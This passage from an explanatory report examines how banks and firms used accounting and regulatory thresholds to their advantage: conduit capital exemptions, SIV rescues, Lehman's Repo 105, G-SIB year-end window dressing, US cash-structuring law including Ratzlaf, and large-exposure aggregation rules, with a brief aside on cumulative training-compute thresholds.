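The exclusion did not apply to the leverage ratio, a separate American requirement that compares core capital with all the assets on the balance sheet, regardless of risk. The agencies refused one commenter's request to exclude conduits from this ratio too, because they wanted it to stay a simple measure based on the accounts. At a minimum of 3 to 5 percent, $10 billion of consolidated assets would still have needed $300 million to $500 million of capital. Banks close to the minimum therefore still had a reason to keep conduits out of their accounts, and expected loss notes let them do this.

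Bens and Monahan (2008), in *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes*, studied how conduit sponsors reacted to FIN 46 and its Canadian counterpart. They found that the volume of ABCP began to decline around the time of FIN 46. In an earlier version of the study, they identified 13 banks that reported restructuring their conduits to avoid consolidation. According to Acharya and colleagues, these included almost every American bank with a large conduit business. Bank of America, for example, used expected loss notes to remove $8 billion from its balance sheet in October 2003. A year later, it ran $45.4 billion of unconsolidated conduits and $7.7 billion of consolidated ones.

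Accounting standards therefore affected banks' behavior, at least for a while. Acharya and colleagues find that the market had grown for years but stopped growing in late 2001, when FASB began reviewing such vehicles, and stayed flat until late 2004. By then the capital exclusion was permanent and the restructuring was largely complete. Commercial banks' liquidity-guaranteed paper rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. Other kinds of sponsor, which had less strict capital rules, showed no such increase.

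The timing suggests that American rules contributed to the growth, but they cannot explain all of it, because sponsors based outside the United States accounted for about 60 percent of ABCP in January 2007. International accounting standards, which many European banks adopted in those years, required them to consolidate their conduits. But most European supervisors still left the assets out of the capital ratio, so European banks also kept the capital saving, without issuing expected loss notes. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for a bank's own assets, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

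### The run of August 2007

On 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value the mortgage securities they held. Within a day, the interest rate on overnight asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP) rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's main short-term rate. Many investors stopped renewing their paper. By December, the amount of ABCP outstanding had fallen from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion, and the average time to maturity from 32 days to 15.

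Acharya and colleagues used this run to test how much protection each guarantee gave. They compared conduits over the four months before and after 9 August, using records of nearly every ABCP sale in the United States. Paper with liquidity guarantees fell by about 19 percent on average, and the change in paper with credit guarantees was not measurably different. Paper from SIVs and conduits with extendible notes fell by about 60 percent. Investors treated liquidity guarantees as equal to credit guarantees, although liquidity guarantees required at most a tenth of the capital.

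By the end of 2008, no conduit with a credit or liquidity guarantee had defaulted on its paper. Defaults affected 7.4 percent of the paper with extendible notes and 16.6 percent of the paper from structured investment vehicles, which amounted to defaults on 2.5 percent of the whole market. For conduits sponsored by commercial banks, the share that defaulted was 0.6 percent.

| If conduits' assets lost | Loss to sponsors | Loss to investors |
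|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $68 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 15 percent | $204 billion | $5.2 billion |

The dollar amounts are rough because the actual loss rates are not public. State Street, which consolidated its conduits in 2009, reported a loss that implied a rate of about 23 percent, but other conduits may have held better assets. The division of losses between sponsors and investors is more reliable because it depends mainly on which conduits repaid their paper.

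Share prices also suggest that the losses fell on sponsors. In a sample of 88 American and European banks, the share price of a bank whose conduits had issued commercial paper equal to its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more over the three days around 9 August 2007 than that of a similar bank without conduits. There was no such relationship in the first seven months of the year.

If the 30 largest bank sponsors had been required to hold the full 8 percent capital against their conduits, they would have needed another $69 billion, about 6 percent of the capital they had. The extra capital would have equalled 8 percent of existing capital at Citigroup and 80 percent at Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank. Sachsen's conduits had issued $12.5 billion of paper, while the bank had core capital of $1.3 billion. It could not honour its guarantees, and on 17 August it became the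 first bank to need a bailout.

Acharya and colleagues concede that an 8 percent capital requirement would not have covered every possible loss. Given their estimate of the profits, they think it would mainly have discouraged banks from setting up the conduits at all.

### Structured investment vehicles

SIVs were supposed to be safer for their sponsors. A SIV held the same kinds of highly rated securities as many conduits, but it financed them with medium-term notes as well as commercial paper. Subordinated notes, whose holders bore the first losses, made up another 4 to 8 percent of its debt. Because a SIV in principle needed to sell new paper less often, its sponsor provided a liquidity line for only part of its debt and usually no credit guarantee.

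A SIV also had a built-in limit on losses. It regularly valued its assets at market prices, and if their value fell too far relative to its debts, it had to stop investing and sell the assets to repay its creditors. This would have protected investors if only one SIV had run into trouble, but in 2007 many SIVs held similar securities, and few investors wanted to buy them.

Citigroup ran seven SIVs, which held about $87 billion of assets in August 2007. In early November it told investors in a regulatory filing that it had no contractual obligation to support them and would not take steps that required it to consolidate them. But on 13 December it announced that it would support them, and it brought their remaining $49 billion of assets onto its balance sheet. In November, HSBC had announced a similar rescue of its two SIVs, which held about $45 billion of assets.

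Citigroup said it was responding to the rating agencies, which were considering downgrading the SIVs' debt. It also had other reasons to prevent a default. Many of the investors who bought SIVs' paper also lent to banks, and after a default they might have charged Citigroup more or stopped lending to it. A forced sale of the SIVs' assets would have pushed down the prices of similar securities that the bank and its customers owned. Letting the SIVs fail would have spared Citigroup the losses on their assets, but nobody could estimate during a run how much the bank would lose as a result of the failure.

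Almost all bank sponsors supported their SIVs. Arteta and colleagues report that most either bought all of a SIV's assets or provided enough funding to keep it from having to sell them. They describe this as honouring an implicit commitment, and conclude that the sponsors had in practice run much the same risk as banks that had given full guarantees. They also say the sponsors might have decided differently had they foreseen how severe the crisis would become. A capital rule based on contracts had counted only the part of this risk that came from the partial liquidity lines.

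### What the exemption reveals about the cost of capital rules

Banks often argue that capital requirements are expensive, but outsiders cannot easily check this. Kisin and Manela (2015), in *The Shadow Cost of Bank Capital Requirements*, found an indirect way to measure the cost. A conduit paid slightly more interest on its paper than a bank paid on its own commercial paper, so using the exemption had a price. A bank that was short of capital would move assets into a conduit for as long as that cost it less than meeting the requirement in another way. At the point where it stops, the two costs should be equal. Therefore:

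Cost of the requirement = extra cost of moving one more dollar ÷ resulting rise in the capital ratio

Suppose a bank has core capital of $9 billion and risk-weighted assets of $100 billion, a ratio of 9 percent, and supervisors want 10 percent. It could raise another $1 billion from shareholders. Or it could move $10 billion of fully weighted loans to a conduit backed by a line that requires no capital:

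Capital ratio: 9 ÷ (100 − 10) = 10%

If the conduit's paper costs 0.03 percentage points more after tax, the bank pays an extra $3 million a year. It now meets the requirement with the same capital and practically the same risks as before.

Kisin and Manela applied this method to the 18 American bank holding companies that provided liquidity guarantees to their own conduits between late 2002 and mid-2007. They estimated that raising the core capital requirement by one percentage point would have cost the companies a combined $220 million or so a year. The average was $14 million per company, or 0.4 percent of annual profit, and Citigroup's cost was about $51 million. Because the difference in interest rates may not capture every cost of using a conduit, they also calculated an upper limit of about $1 billion a year for the group.

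In a summary of the research, Manela (2016) explains that these figures measure the cost of complying with the rule. That cost could be low because banks had a cheap way around the rule, so the figures do not show that equity itself is cheap. Under the common assumption that equity costs more than debt only because interest is tax-deductible, he and Kisin find that regulators would have had to raise the requirement by ten percentage points to increase banks' true capital by one.

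The estimates apply to small increases in capital requirements during an economic expansion, while the exemption was still available. A bank that had to hold capital against its conduits could face a much higher cost. Kisin and Manela also assume that banks used conduits mainly to save capital. If conduits had other benefits, the real cost of the requirement was even lower than estimated.

### Capital rules and other explanations

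Conduits existed before Basel I, so capital arbitrage cannot fully explain them. Banks earned fees from them, and customers got low-cost financing. Money market funds were also growing in the years before the crisis and needed safe short-term securities. This demand helps explain why banks could sell so much paper at such low interest rates, but not why they mostly backed it with the guarantee that saved capital.

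Acharya and colleagues also tested whether banks with less capital used conduits more, using data on 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. Banks whose ratio of equity to assets was 2.6 percentage points lower typically had more liquidity-guaranteed paper, by about 10 percent of their equity. This is a large difference, since the average bank had such paper equal to 25 percent of its equity. They found no similar relationship for credit guarantees, which protected investors equally well but saved no capital. If weaker banks had simply wanted more conduit business, they should have used more of both guarantees.

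The evidence is less clear for the regulatory capital ratio. Banks with a lower ratio had somewhat more liquidity-guaranteed paper, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Acharya and colleagues expected a weak result because banks used conduits to keep this ratio high. That is plausible, but they would also have counted a strong relationship as support, so this test could hardly have counted against their explanation. In Kisin and Manela's American data, sponsors had lower core capital ratios than other bank holding companies, averaging 9 percent against 13.3 percent. But the sponsors were also about a hundred times larger on average, and large banks may have lower ratios for other reasons.

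The main challenge to the capital arbitrage explanation comes from Arteta and colleagues, who studied only "credit-arbitrage" vehicles. These vehicles, which included SIVs and conduits that bought securities on the market instead of lending to the sponsor's customers, held about $700 billion in mid-2007. The researchers compared vehicles under American and European capital rules and found no evidence that the rules affected which banks sponsored them.

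Arteta and colleagues found stronger links between sponsorship and how banks were owned and run. Government-controlled banks, especially the German Landesbanks, were more likely to sponsor such vehicles, as were banks without a large shareholder to monitor the managers. Banks with better pay practices were less likely to. These vehicles earned a small, steady profit in most years but could lose a great deal in a rare crisis, which suited managers whose pay depended on current earnings, particularly if shareholders could not see the risk. They found only weak evidence that banks relied on the prospect of a government rescue, and could not formally rule out that banks had underestimated the risk, or had accepted a sensible risk and been unlucky.

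The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different vehicles. The largest group of conduits, with about $650 billion of paper in mid-2007, mainly financed the bills and loans of banks' customers. Arteta and colleagues accept that banks moved some of this lending into conduits to escape capital requirements, but they do not think the requirements were the main reason banks bet on highly rated securities. In the $10 billion example, an American bank using a conduit with a 364-day line saved $720 million of capital on ordinary loans after 2004 but only $144 million on AAA securities, which is consistent with their view.

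An early version of *Securitization Without Risk Transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2012) called regulatory arbitrage "the main motive" for setting up conduits. The published version calls it "an important motive", which fits the evidence better. Capital rules explain well why banks chose the liquidity guarantee and why they put customer loans into conduits, but they explain less well why only some banks used conduits to build up large holdings of mortgage securities.

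### Closing the gap after the crisis

In January 2010, as FAS 167 was bringing conduits onto balance sheets, the American agencies ended the exclusion. Banks could phase in the effect over a year, after which $10 billion of ordinary loans in a consolidated conduit required $800 million of capital, the same as loans the bank held directly. The agencies also gave themselves the power to treat a vehicle as part of the bank for capital purposes even if accounting rules kept it off the balance sheet, so a bank that restructured its conduit just enough to satisfy its auditors could no longer be sure of a lower capital requirement.

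Basel III, the international standards that followed the crisis, added a leverage ratio, which requires a bank to have core capital of at least 3 percent of its total exposure, without risk weights. The older American leverage ratio excluded off-balance-sheet conduits, but the Basel III ratio also counts promises to lend. Under the version the Basel Committee published in 2014, an ordinary liquidity line for a securitization vehicle counted at half its value.

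Assets held directly: $10 billion × 3% = $300 million

Liquidity line for the same assets: $10 billion × 50% × 3% = $150 million

The liquidity line now requires half as much capital as holding the assets directly, up from a tenth. Because the leverage ratio ignores risk, it can encourage banks to favor riskier assets, as Basel I's broad weights did, so the Basel Committee uses it alongside the risk-weighted ratio.

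Neither ratio covers support that a bank has not promised. In 2017 the Basel Committee issued guidelines on step-in risk, the risk that a bank will support an unconsolidated entity in trouble without a contractual obligation, or beyond what its contract requires. A bank has to list the entities it sponsors, invests in or is otherwise closely involved with, and judge which it might rescue. Warning signs include the bank's name on the entity, past support, heavy reliance on short-term debt, and investors who expect the bank to help. The bank then estimates the possible cost, decides how to prepare for it, and reports the results to its supervisor.

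The guidelines leave the response to banks and their supervisors instead of imposing an automatic capital charge, which the Committee had explored in a 2015 consultation. A fixed charge would have been hard to set because the obligation is unwritten, and it might have convinced investors that a rescue was certain.

Without one, much depends on the bank's own honesty and foresight. Citigroup's SIVs would have shown several of the warning signs in 2006, but Citigroup itself would have made the first estimate of the risk, and in November 2007 it was still denying that it would take the SIVs onto its balance sheet.

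## Lehman's Repo 105: shrinking the balance sheet on reporting dates

Enron and the sponsors of conduits placed assets in vehicles that could hold them for years, but Lehman Brothers sent securities to outside firms for only about a week around the end of each quarter and then took them back. These transactions, which Lehman called Repo 105, removed roughly $50 billion from its balance sheet in each of the last two quarterly reports it filed before its bankruptcy in September 2008. Consolidation rules did not put the securities back on the balance sheet, because the outside firms were independent of Lehman.

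*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), by the examiner in the bankruptcy case, gives the fullest account of the practice, reconstructed from internal emails, accounting records and interviews with former staff.

### From a loan to a sale

A repurchase agreement, or repo, is in substance a short-term loan with securities as collateral. A bank hands over bonds worth 102, receives 100 in cash, and agrees to buy the bonds back a week later for 100 plus interest. The extra 2 in bonds, called the "haircut", protects the lender if the bonds fall in value. The bank still receives the bonds' income and must buy them back whatever their price. It normally records the repo as borrowing, so the bonds stay on its balance sheet, and the cash and the debt are added to it.

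In a Repo 105 transaction, Lehman handed over bonds worth at least 105 for the same 100 of cash. (A version for shares, Repo 108, required at least 108, and the totals below include both.) Lehman used the same contracts and largely the same counterparties as in its ordinary repos, and the counterparties usually had not asked for the extra collateral. Lehman offered it because of FAS 140, the accounting standard that also exempted "qualifying" SPEs from consolidation.

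Under FAS 140, a firm that had agreed to buy back its securities still controlled them if it held enough cash from the deal to cover "substantially all" of the cost of replacing them. It then had to report the deal as a loan. FASB's guidance indicated that 98 percent was clearly enough, and that other arrangements typically fell well outside the guideline.

Ordinary repo: 100 ÷ 102 ≈ 98%

Repo 105: 100 ÷ 105 ≈ 95%

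Lehman concluded that at 95 percent it had given up control and could record a sale. It took bonds worth 105 off its balance sheet and added 100 of cash, plus a derivative worth 5 for its right to buy the bonds back for 100. It recorded no debt, although it still had to pay the 100 within days. Lehman's accounting systems treated every repo as a loan, so its staff had to change these entries by hand.

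### The effect on leverage

Recording a sale only replaced bonds with cash on Lehman's balance sheet. To lower its leverage, Lehman also had to use the cash to repay other debts. Valukas shows both steps with a simplified balance sheet, in billions of dollars, that ignores the haircut.

| | Before | Ordinary repo of 50, cash used to repay debt | Repo 105 of 50, cash still held | Repo 105 of 50, cash used to repay debt |
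|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 7.5 | 7.5 | 57.5 | 7.5 |
| Securities | 350 | 350 | 300 | 300 |
| Other assets | 442.5 | 442.5 | 442.5 | 442.5 |
| Total assets | 800 | 800 | 800 | 750 |
| Equity | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Assets divided by equity | 30 | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| Net leverage | 17 | 17 | 17 | 15 |

Net leverage was Lehman's preferred measure. It left out some assets, mainly loans Lehman had made against other firms' securities, and divided the rest by a version of equity that excluded goodwill. A few days into the new quarter, Lehman borrowed money to buy the bonds back, and its assets and debts rose again.

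| End of quarter | Repo 105 outstanding | Net leverage reported | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, noted in its working papers that an item usually counted as material if it moved net leverage by 0.1, a change that required about $1.8 billion. Repo 105 moved net leverage by 17 to 19 times that threshold.

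Reported net leverage fell by 4.0 between November and May, but it would have fallen by 3.9 without Repo 105, so the trades explain very little of the improvement. But once Lehman had used them in November, it needed a similar amount in each later quarter to keep its reported leverage from jumping. In April 2008 Bart McDade, who became Lehman's president that June, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on" in an email. He had recently recommended a cap on its use.

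### Why Lehman paid extra

From mid-2007, investors and rating agencies pressed investment banks to reduce their leverage. A downgrade would have forced Lehman to post more collateral to its trading partners. Lehman could have raised equity, but its chief executive, Richard Fuld, thought that would look bad. It could also have sold the property and corporate loans it most wanted to be rid of, but only at a large loss, and the low prices might have made investors doubt the values it gave its remaining assets.

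Repo 105 let Lehman report lower leverage while keeping its risky assets. Most of the bonds it used were government or agency securities that trade easily. Lehman could have sold these bonds outright instead, and managers short of their targets treated the two methods as alternatives. The day before the February quarter ended, the head of one trading division wrote to a colleague that "cost is irrelevant" and asked for another $2 billion, through Repo 105 or outright sales.

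Some witnesses told Valukas that the trades also raised short-term money, while acknowledging that the overall aim was to meet balance sheet targets. He accepts that the trades raised money, but Lehman could have borrowed against the same bonds more cheaply in an ordinary repo. Martin Kelly, Lehman's global financial controller, said the trades had no substance and that he had warned two successive chief financial officers about the risk to the firm's reputation.

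One of Lehman's internal guidelines limited Repo 105 at the end of a month to 120 percent of that month's daily average. In November 2006, the average was $18.1 billion, which allowed about $21.7 billion at month-end, but Lehman had planned for $24.6 billion. Ed Grieb, Kelly's predecessor, said the guideline was meant to ensure that the trades had a business purpose. Valukas thinks it was meant to keep them from attracting attention, and found that Lehman did not follow it. Lehman also exceeded its overall cap, which was $25 billion in January 2008, by about $25 billion in each of the next two quarters.

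### An English legal opinion

FAS 140's second condition was that the securities be beyond the reach of Lehman's creditors even if Lehman went bankrupt. Auditors usually wanted a lawyer's opinion that the transfer was a "true sale", and Lehman could not find an American law firm willing to give one. American courts had classified repos differently for different purposes. The Supreme Court treated them as loans in a 1994 tax case, while a federal court in New York treated one as a sale in a 1998 dispute over the liquidation of the securities.

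Linklaters, a London law firm, gave Lehman the opinion under English law. It was addressed only to Lehman's European broker-dealer, covered repos under a standard international contract, and did not mention American accounting rules. Lehman therefore ran the trades through London, even when the bonds belonged to an American subsidiary:

1. The American subsidiary passed bonds worth 105 to the London company in an internal repo.
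2. The London company passed them to an outside counterparty for 100 in cash.
3. Lehman's parent company added 5, so that the American subsidiary received 105.
4. When the trade ended, the bonds returned by the same route.

Lehman reported as a consolidated group, so the London company's sale lowered the whole firm's leverage. Bonds from American subsidiaries made up a fifth to a third of the total at each of the three quarter-ends. Grieb knew that Lehman had no American legal opinion and that American bonds were going to London for these trades. He told Valukas this had not worried him "because I never linked the issues in my head".

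ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says* cites a news report that there was no suggestion Linklaters had broken UK law. Valukas did not decide whether the trades complied with FAS 140, because his objection did not depend on it. Lehman told investors in its accounts that it treated repos as financing and never mentioned that Repo 105 was an exception. Its directors, the rating agencies and government regulators all said they had not known about Repo 105 and would have wanted to. Valukas found enough evidence to support claims against Fuld and three former chief financial officers for breach of duty, and against Ernst & Young for malpractice, which is a lower standard than finding them liable.

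### Closing the accounting route

FASB removed the cash test in 2011. Accounting Today's *FASB Changes Rules Lehman-like Repo Agreements* quotes FASB chairman Leslie Seidman as saying that accountants would no longer consider a firm's "ability to fulfill its contractual rights and obligations" when judging control. Under FASB's *ASU 2011-03* (2011), control depends on the agreement itself. A firm that has both the right and the obligation to buy back the same or very similar securities before they mature generally still controls them and has to report a loan. FASB noted that lenders in some markets advance 80 percent or less of the securities' value but made no exception for those markets, so a larger haircut no longer turns a repo into a sale.

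The change deals with how a firm classifies a trade, but a bank can shrink its balance sheet on a reporting date without misclassifying anything. It can let ordinary repos expire in the last week of December, close some derivatives, and rebuild both in January. The balance sheet for 31 December is then accurate but not typical. Accountants and supervisors call this practice window dressing.

### Window dressing by the largest banks

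Since the 2008 crisis, supervisors have required extra capital from global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would do the most damage to the financial system. Each bank's score is based on its size, complexity and links to other financial firms, and is calculated mostly from year-end figures. The Basel Committee classifies a bank as a G-SIB if it scores at least 130 basis points. The surcharge is 1 percent of risk-weighted assets for scores of 130 to 229 and 1.5 percent for scores of 230 to 329, and rises in further steps above that.

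Suppose a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets has a score of 235 for most of the year but lowers it to 228 on 31 December. Its surcharge falls from $15 billion to $10 billion, and the lower surcharge applies long after the bank has returned to its usual size.

In *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) used data from a special Basel Committee survey to investigate whether banks do this. According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*, the Committee's research attributes around half of the observed year-end contractions to window dressing. The other half would have different causes, such as customers trading less in late December.

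A Bank for International Settlements study of banks in the European Union (abstract on Mondo Visione) found that global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) shrank enough at year-end to reduce their capital surcharges or avoid the designation. They mainly cut derivatives and dealings with other financial firms. Banks with less room above their capital requirements shrank more, which is hard to explain by a seasonal lull alone.

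In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed replacing the year-end values with averages over the year. It considered daily, month-end and quarter-end figures, and favoured daily ones because they would remove the incentive for window dressing, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee consultative document G-SIBs revised assessment framework* (2024).

Banks disputed the need for this. GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three financial industry associations, replied that the proposal did not rest on robust evidence. The Financial Services Forum, which represents large American banks, argued that any temporary changes had been minor. All four groups speak for banks whose surcharges could rise, but they have a point that the size of the effect matters, since collecting daily data costs money. Even a small change, though, can be worth a lot to a bank close to a threshold. The Basel Committee (2025)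 did not yet use the new method in its 2025 assessment, which relied on banks' figures for the end of the 2024 financial year.

### Snapshots, averages and running totals

The choice between these averages matters. Suppose a bank has assets of 400 but moves 50 off its balance sheet for the first five and last five days of every 91-day quarter.

| What the rule measures | Result | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
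| Assets on the last day | 350 | 12.5% |
| Average of three month-ends | 383.3 | 4.2% |
| Average of all 91 days | 394.5 | 1.4% |

To lower the daily average by 12.5 percent, the bank would have to keep the 50 off its balance sheet for the whole quarter. If it really sells the assets, it becomes a smaller bank, which is what the rule was meant to encourage. If it only misclassifies a loan as a sale, as Valukas's evidence suggests Lehman did in substance, it can renew the trade every week and lower the average too, at nine times the cost. Averaging therefore makes timing less useful, but it still depends on an accurate rule for what counts.

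A running total is even harder to manage by timing because, unlike the assets on a balance sheet, it never falls. If a rule had counted all the money Lehman borrowed during a quarter, including through Repo 105, each trade would have increased the total. Training compute is also cumulative, since pausing a run does not undo the operations already performed. A firm can still keep the total low by starting a new count, for instance by claiming that the next stage of work is a separate project. A cumulative rule therefore needs to specify when the count begins and what, if anything, resets it to zero.

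## Cash reporting and connected borrowers: rules that add pieces together

To apply a consolidation rule, an accountant must decide who controls a vehicle or bears its risk. Other rules add pieces together without requiring that decision. A US bank adds up the cash that one person brings in during a day to determine whether it must file a report, and prosecutors can charge someone who splits a deposit to avoid that report. When a bank applies its lending limit, it must count borrowers as one if they would probably fail together, even if they have different owners.

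### The $10,000 report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires a US bank, not its customer, to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. These reports help investigators trace criminal money.

The *Aggregation* section of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out which cash transactions a bank must add together. All the bank's domestic branches count as one institution. Several cash transactions count as one if the bank knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000, either paid in or paid out, in one business day. Cash deposited at night or over a weekend counts towards the next business day.

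Suppose a shop owner has $18,000 in cash, and each bank knows whose money it is receiving.

| How the owner deposits it | Does a bank have to report? |
|---|---|
| $18,000 at once | Yes |
| $9,000 at each of two branches of one bank, same day | Yes |
| $9,000 in person and $9,000 through an employee, same bank and day | Yes |
| $9,000 on Saturday and $9,000 on Monday, same bank | Yes |
| $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, same bank | No |
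| $9,000 at each of two banks, same day | No |

The banks have nothing to report under the last two arrangements, but the owner commits a crime by choosing either one to avoid a report.

### The offence of structuring

Congress created that crime in 1986. Until then, prosecutors had relied on general laws against concealing facts from the government. Some appeals courts accepted this approach and others rejected it, as Justice Harry Blackmun recounts in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). One ground for rejecting it was that customers had no legal duty to keep a transaction in one piece.

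The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* now forbids anyone to structure a transaction with "one or more" financial institutions to evade the reporting requirements. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person breaks another law at the same time or structures as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

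The offence depends on purpose. A shop owner who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday because those were the day's takings has done nothing wrong. The total also matters. A 1986 Senate report explained that someone who splits $2,000 into four $500 transactions would not be liable, because no bank would have had to report the $2,000.

### What Waldemar Ratzlaf had to know

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. The casino gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000, but would accept a cashier's check, which a bank issues and guarantees. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks.

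The banks told him that they also had to report large cash transactions. At some banks, he and his wife each tried to buy a check, but cancelled when they heard that this would also be reported. He returned to the casino with $76,000 in checks of $9,500, each from a different bank.

A jury found that Ratzlaf knew about the reporting duty and had split his purchases to avoid it. The judge had told the jurors it did not matter whether he knew that splitting was illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four, because the law at the time punished only a person "willfully violating" the ban. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the offence already required a purpose of evading the report, so "willfully" would add nothing unless it meant knowing that splitting was illegal.

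Ginsburg also rejected the government's argument that nobody structures innocently, because people often arrange their affairs around a threshold without breaking any law. In 1873 the Court had said that a man who owed $20 could lawfully pay with two $10 checks to avoid a two-cent tax on bank checks of $20 or more. In Ginsburg's day, many taxpayers gave a relative $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day to stay within the annual limit for untaxed gifts.

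Blackmun thought the comparison with tax failed. Tax law has many thresholds, applied yearly and partly designed to influence behaviour, so some avoidance is part of the scheme. By contrast, a customer who avoids the cash report deprives the government of all the information the report would have contained. He also predicted that proving a defendant knew the law would be difficult or impossible in most cases. Ginsburg replied that jurors could infer this knowledge from the defendant's conduct, as they already did in prosecutions under related provisions.

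Congress sided with Blackmun within nine months. In September 1994 it gave the structuring ban its own penalty clause, which applies to "whoever violates this section" and omits the word "willfully". Prosecutors no longer have to prove that a person knew structuring was a crime, but they still have to prove that the person meant to evade the report, which implies knowing that banks file one.

### Several banks, and suspicion

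Ratzlaf's purchases show that a bank's duty is narrower than its customer's. A bank has to add up only the transactions it knows about, which in practice are its own, so each bank that sold him a single $9,500 check had nothing to report. The criminal ban on customers covers purchases at all banks together, but prosecutors can use it only after somebody has noticed the pattern. When the Ratzlafs tried to buy two checks at one bank, the staff immediately added them up, and the couple went elsewhere.

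Suspicious-activity reports partly fill this gap. A bank has to file one if it suspects that a customer is arranging transactions totaling $5,000 or more to evade the cash report, and it must not tell the customer. A bank can therefore report a $9,500 purchase that falls outside the cash rule. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau, so investigators can compare what different banks have noticed. A cancelled purchase like the Ratzlafs' would give a bank good reason to file today, but a customer who buys one check at each bank and asks no questions is much harder to spot.

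### Lawful money

The government never claimed that Ratzlaf's cash came from crime. Ginsburg gave other examples of people who could be prosecuted under a ban without a knowledge requirement. One was a business owner who brings $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, because she thinks the reports make a tax audit more likely. Others might fear a record of the cash would attract burglars, or might want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Blackmun doubted that the law would apply to a business owner with real commercial reasons for frequent deposits, but government lawyers had conceded at the hearing that she could face prosecution. The 1994 change removed the protection the Court had given such people.

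The government could also take the money without convicting anyone. A 1986 law allowed civil forfeiture of cash involved in structuring and did not require willfulness. In one case, the account owner had received a cash gift from an elderly woman who kept hundreds of thousands of dollars in her house, and had deposited it in several steps. A lower court ruled for the government without a trial, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 1992 because a jury might have believed that the recipient wanted to protect the woman's privacy and keep burglars away.

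The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) later seized the bank accounts of small businesses based only on their deposit patterns. After public criticism, it announced in 2014 that it would generally stop seizing lawfully earned money solely for structuring. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 put a similar limit into law, allowing the IRS to seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime. Congress did not change the offence itself, so a person who structures lawful money can still be prosecuted.

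### Borrowers that would fail together

A bank that makes one very large loan can fail if the borrower fails. The ordinary capital ratio offers little protection, because its formulas assume that a bank makes many small loans. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Large exposures* standard therefore limits what a bank may have at risk with any one borrower to 25 percent of its core capital, or 15 percent when one global systemically important bank lends to another. The bank must report any exposure of 10 percent or more of its core capital to its supervisor.

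Without an aggregation rule, a bank could lend 20 percent of its capital to each of several companies that depend on one another. The standard treats borrowers as one if either of these conditions holds:

- **Control.** One borrower controls the other. Owning more than half of the votes settles this automatically. Otherwise the bank considers voting agreements, rights to appoint directors, influence over management, and accounting standards.
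- **Economic interdependence.** If one borrower got into financial trouble, the other would probably have trouble repaying as well. Signs include earning at least half of one's income from the other borrower, guaranteeing a debt too large for the guarantor to survive paying, or relying on the same source of money for repayment.

Suppose a bank has core capital of 1,000, so its limit is 250. It lends to Alder, to Alder's subsidiary Birch, and to Elm, an independent company that makes parts.

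| Borrower | Loan | Link to Alder | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 120 | – | 120 |
| Birch | 60 | Alder owns all of it | 180 |
| Elm | 90 | Gets 70 percent of its income from Alder | 270 |

No single loan comes near the limit, and the loans to Alder and Birch together are also below it. Adding Elm's loan brings the group to 27 percent of core capital, which is over the limit, so the bank has to inform its supervisor immediately and reduce the exposure quickly. An accountant would consolidate Birch with Alder but leave Elm out, because Alder neither owns shares in Elm nor directs its business. The ownership makes little difference to the bank, because if Alder collapses, Elm loses most of its income and the bank may lose on all three loans.

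The bank can bring the group's total back down to 180 by showing its supervisor that Elm would find other customers in time. This exception is sensible because some suppliers can replace a large customer, but the bank making that judgment also wants to keep lending.

The aggregation rule also has a threshold. To save effort, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision expects banks to look for economic interdependence only where the exposure to an individual borrower exceeds 5 percent of core capital, which is 50 in the example. If the bank lends 45 to each of six small suppliers that all depend on the same factory, and nothing to the factory itself, it has 270 at risk if the factory fails, but no single exposure is large enough to trigger the search.

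Under the large exposures standard, a bank that lowers its exposure to a borrower because somebody else has guaranteed the loan must record an exposure to the guarantor. If the standard had applied in 1997 and Barclays had used Enron's guarantee to lower its exposure to Chewco, its $240 million loan to Chewco would have counted towards the bank's limit for Enron, whatever the accountants decided about Chewco's equity. A bank must also consider exposures that it holds through a fund or a securitization, according to *Large exposures standard*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements.

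Under this standard, the bank must add Elm's loan to Alder's even if Elm borrowed for ordinary reasons, so nobody has to prove a motive. The standard also avoids the problem that cash reporting has when several banks are involved. It is meant to limit each bank's losses, so each bank needs to count only its own loans, and as a lender it can ask borrowers about their customers and funding.

### Merger filings

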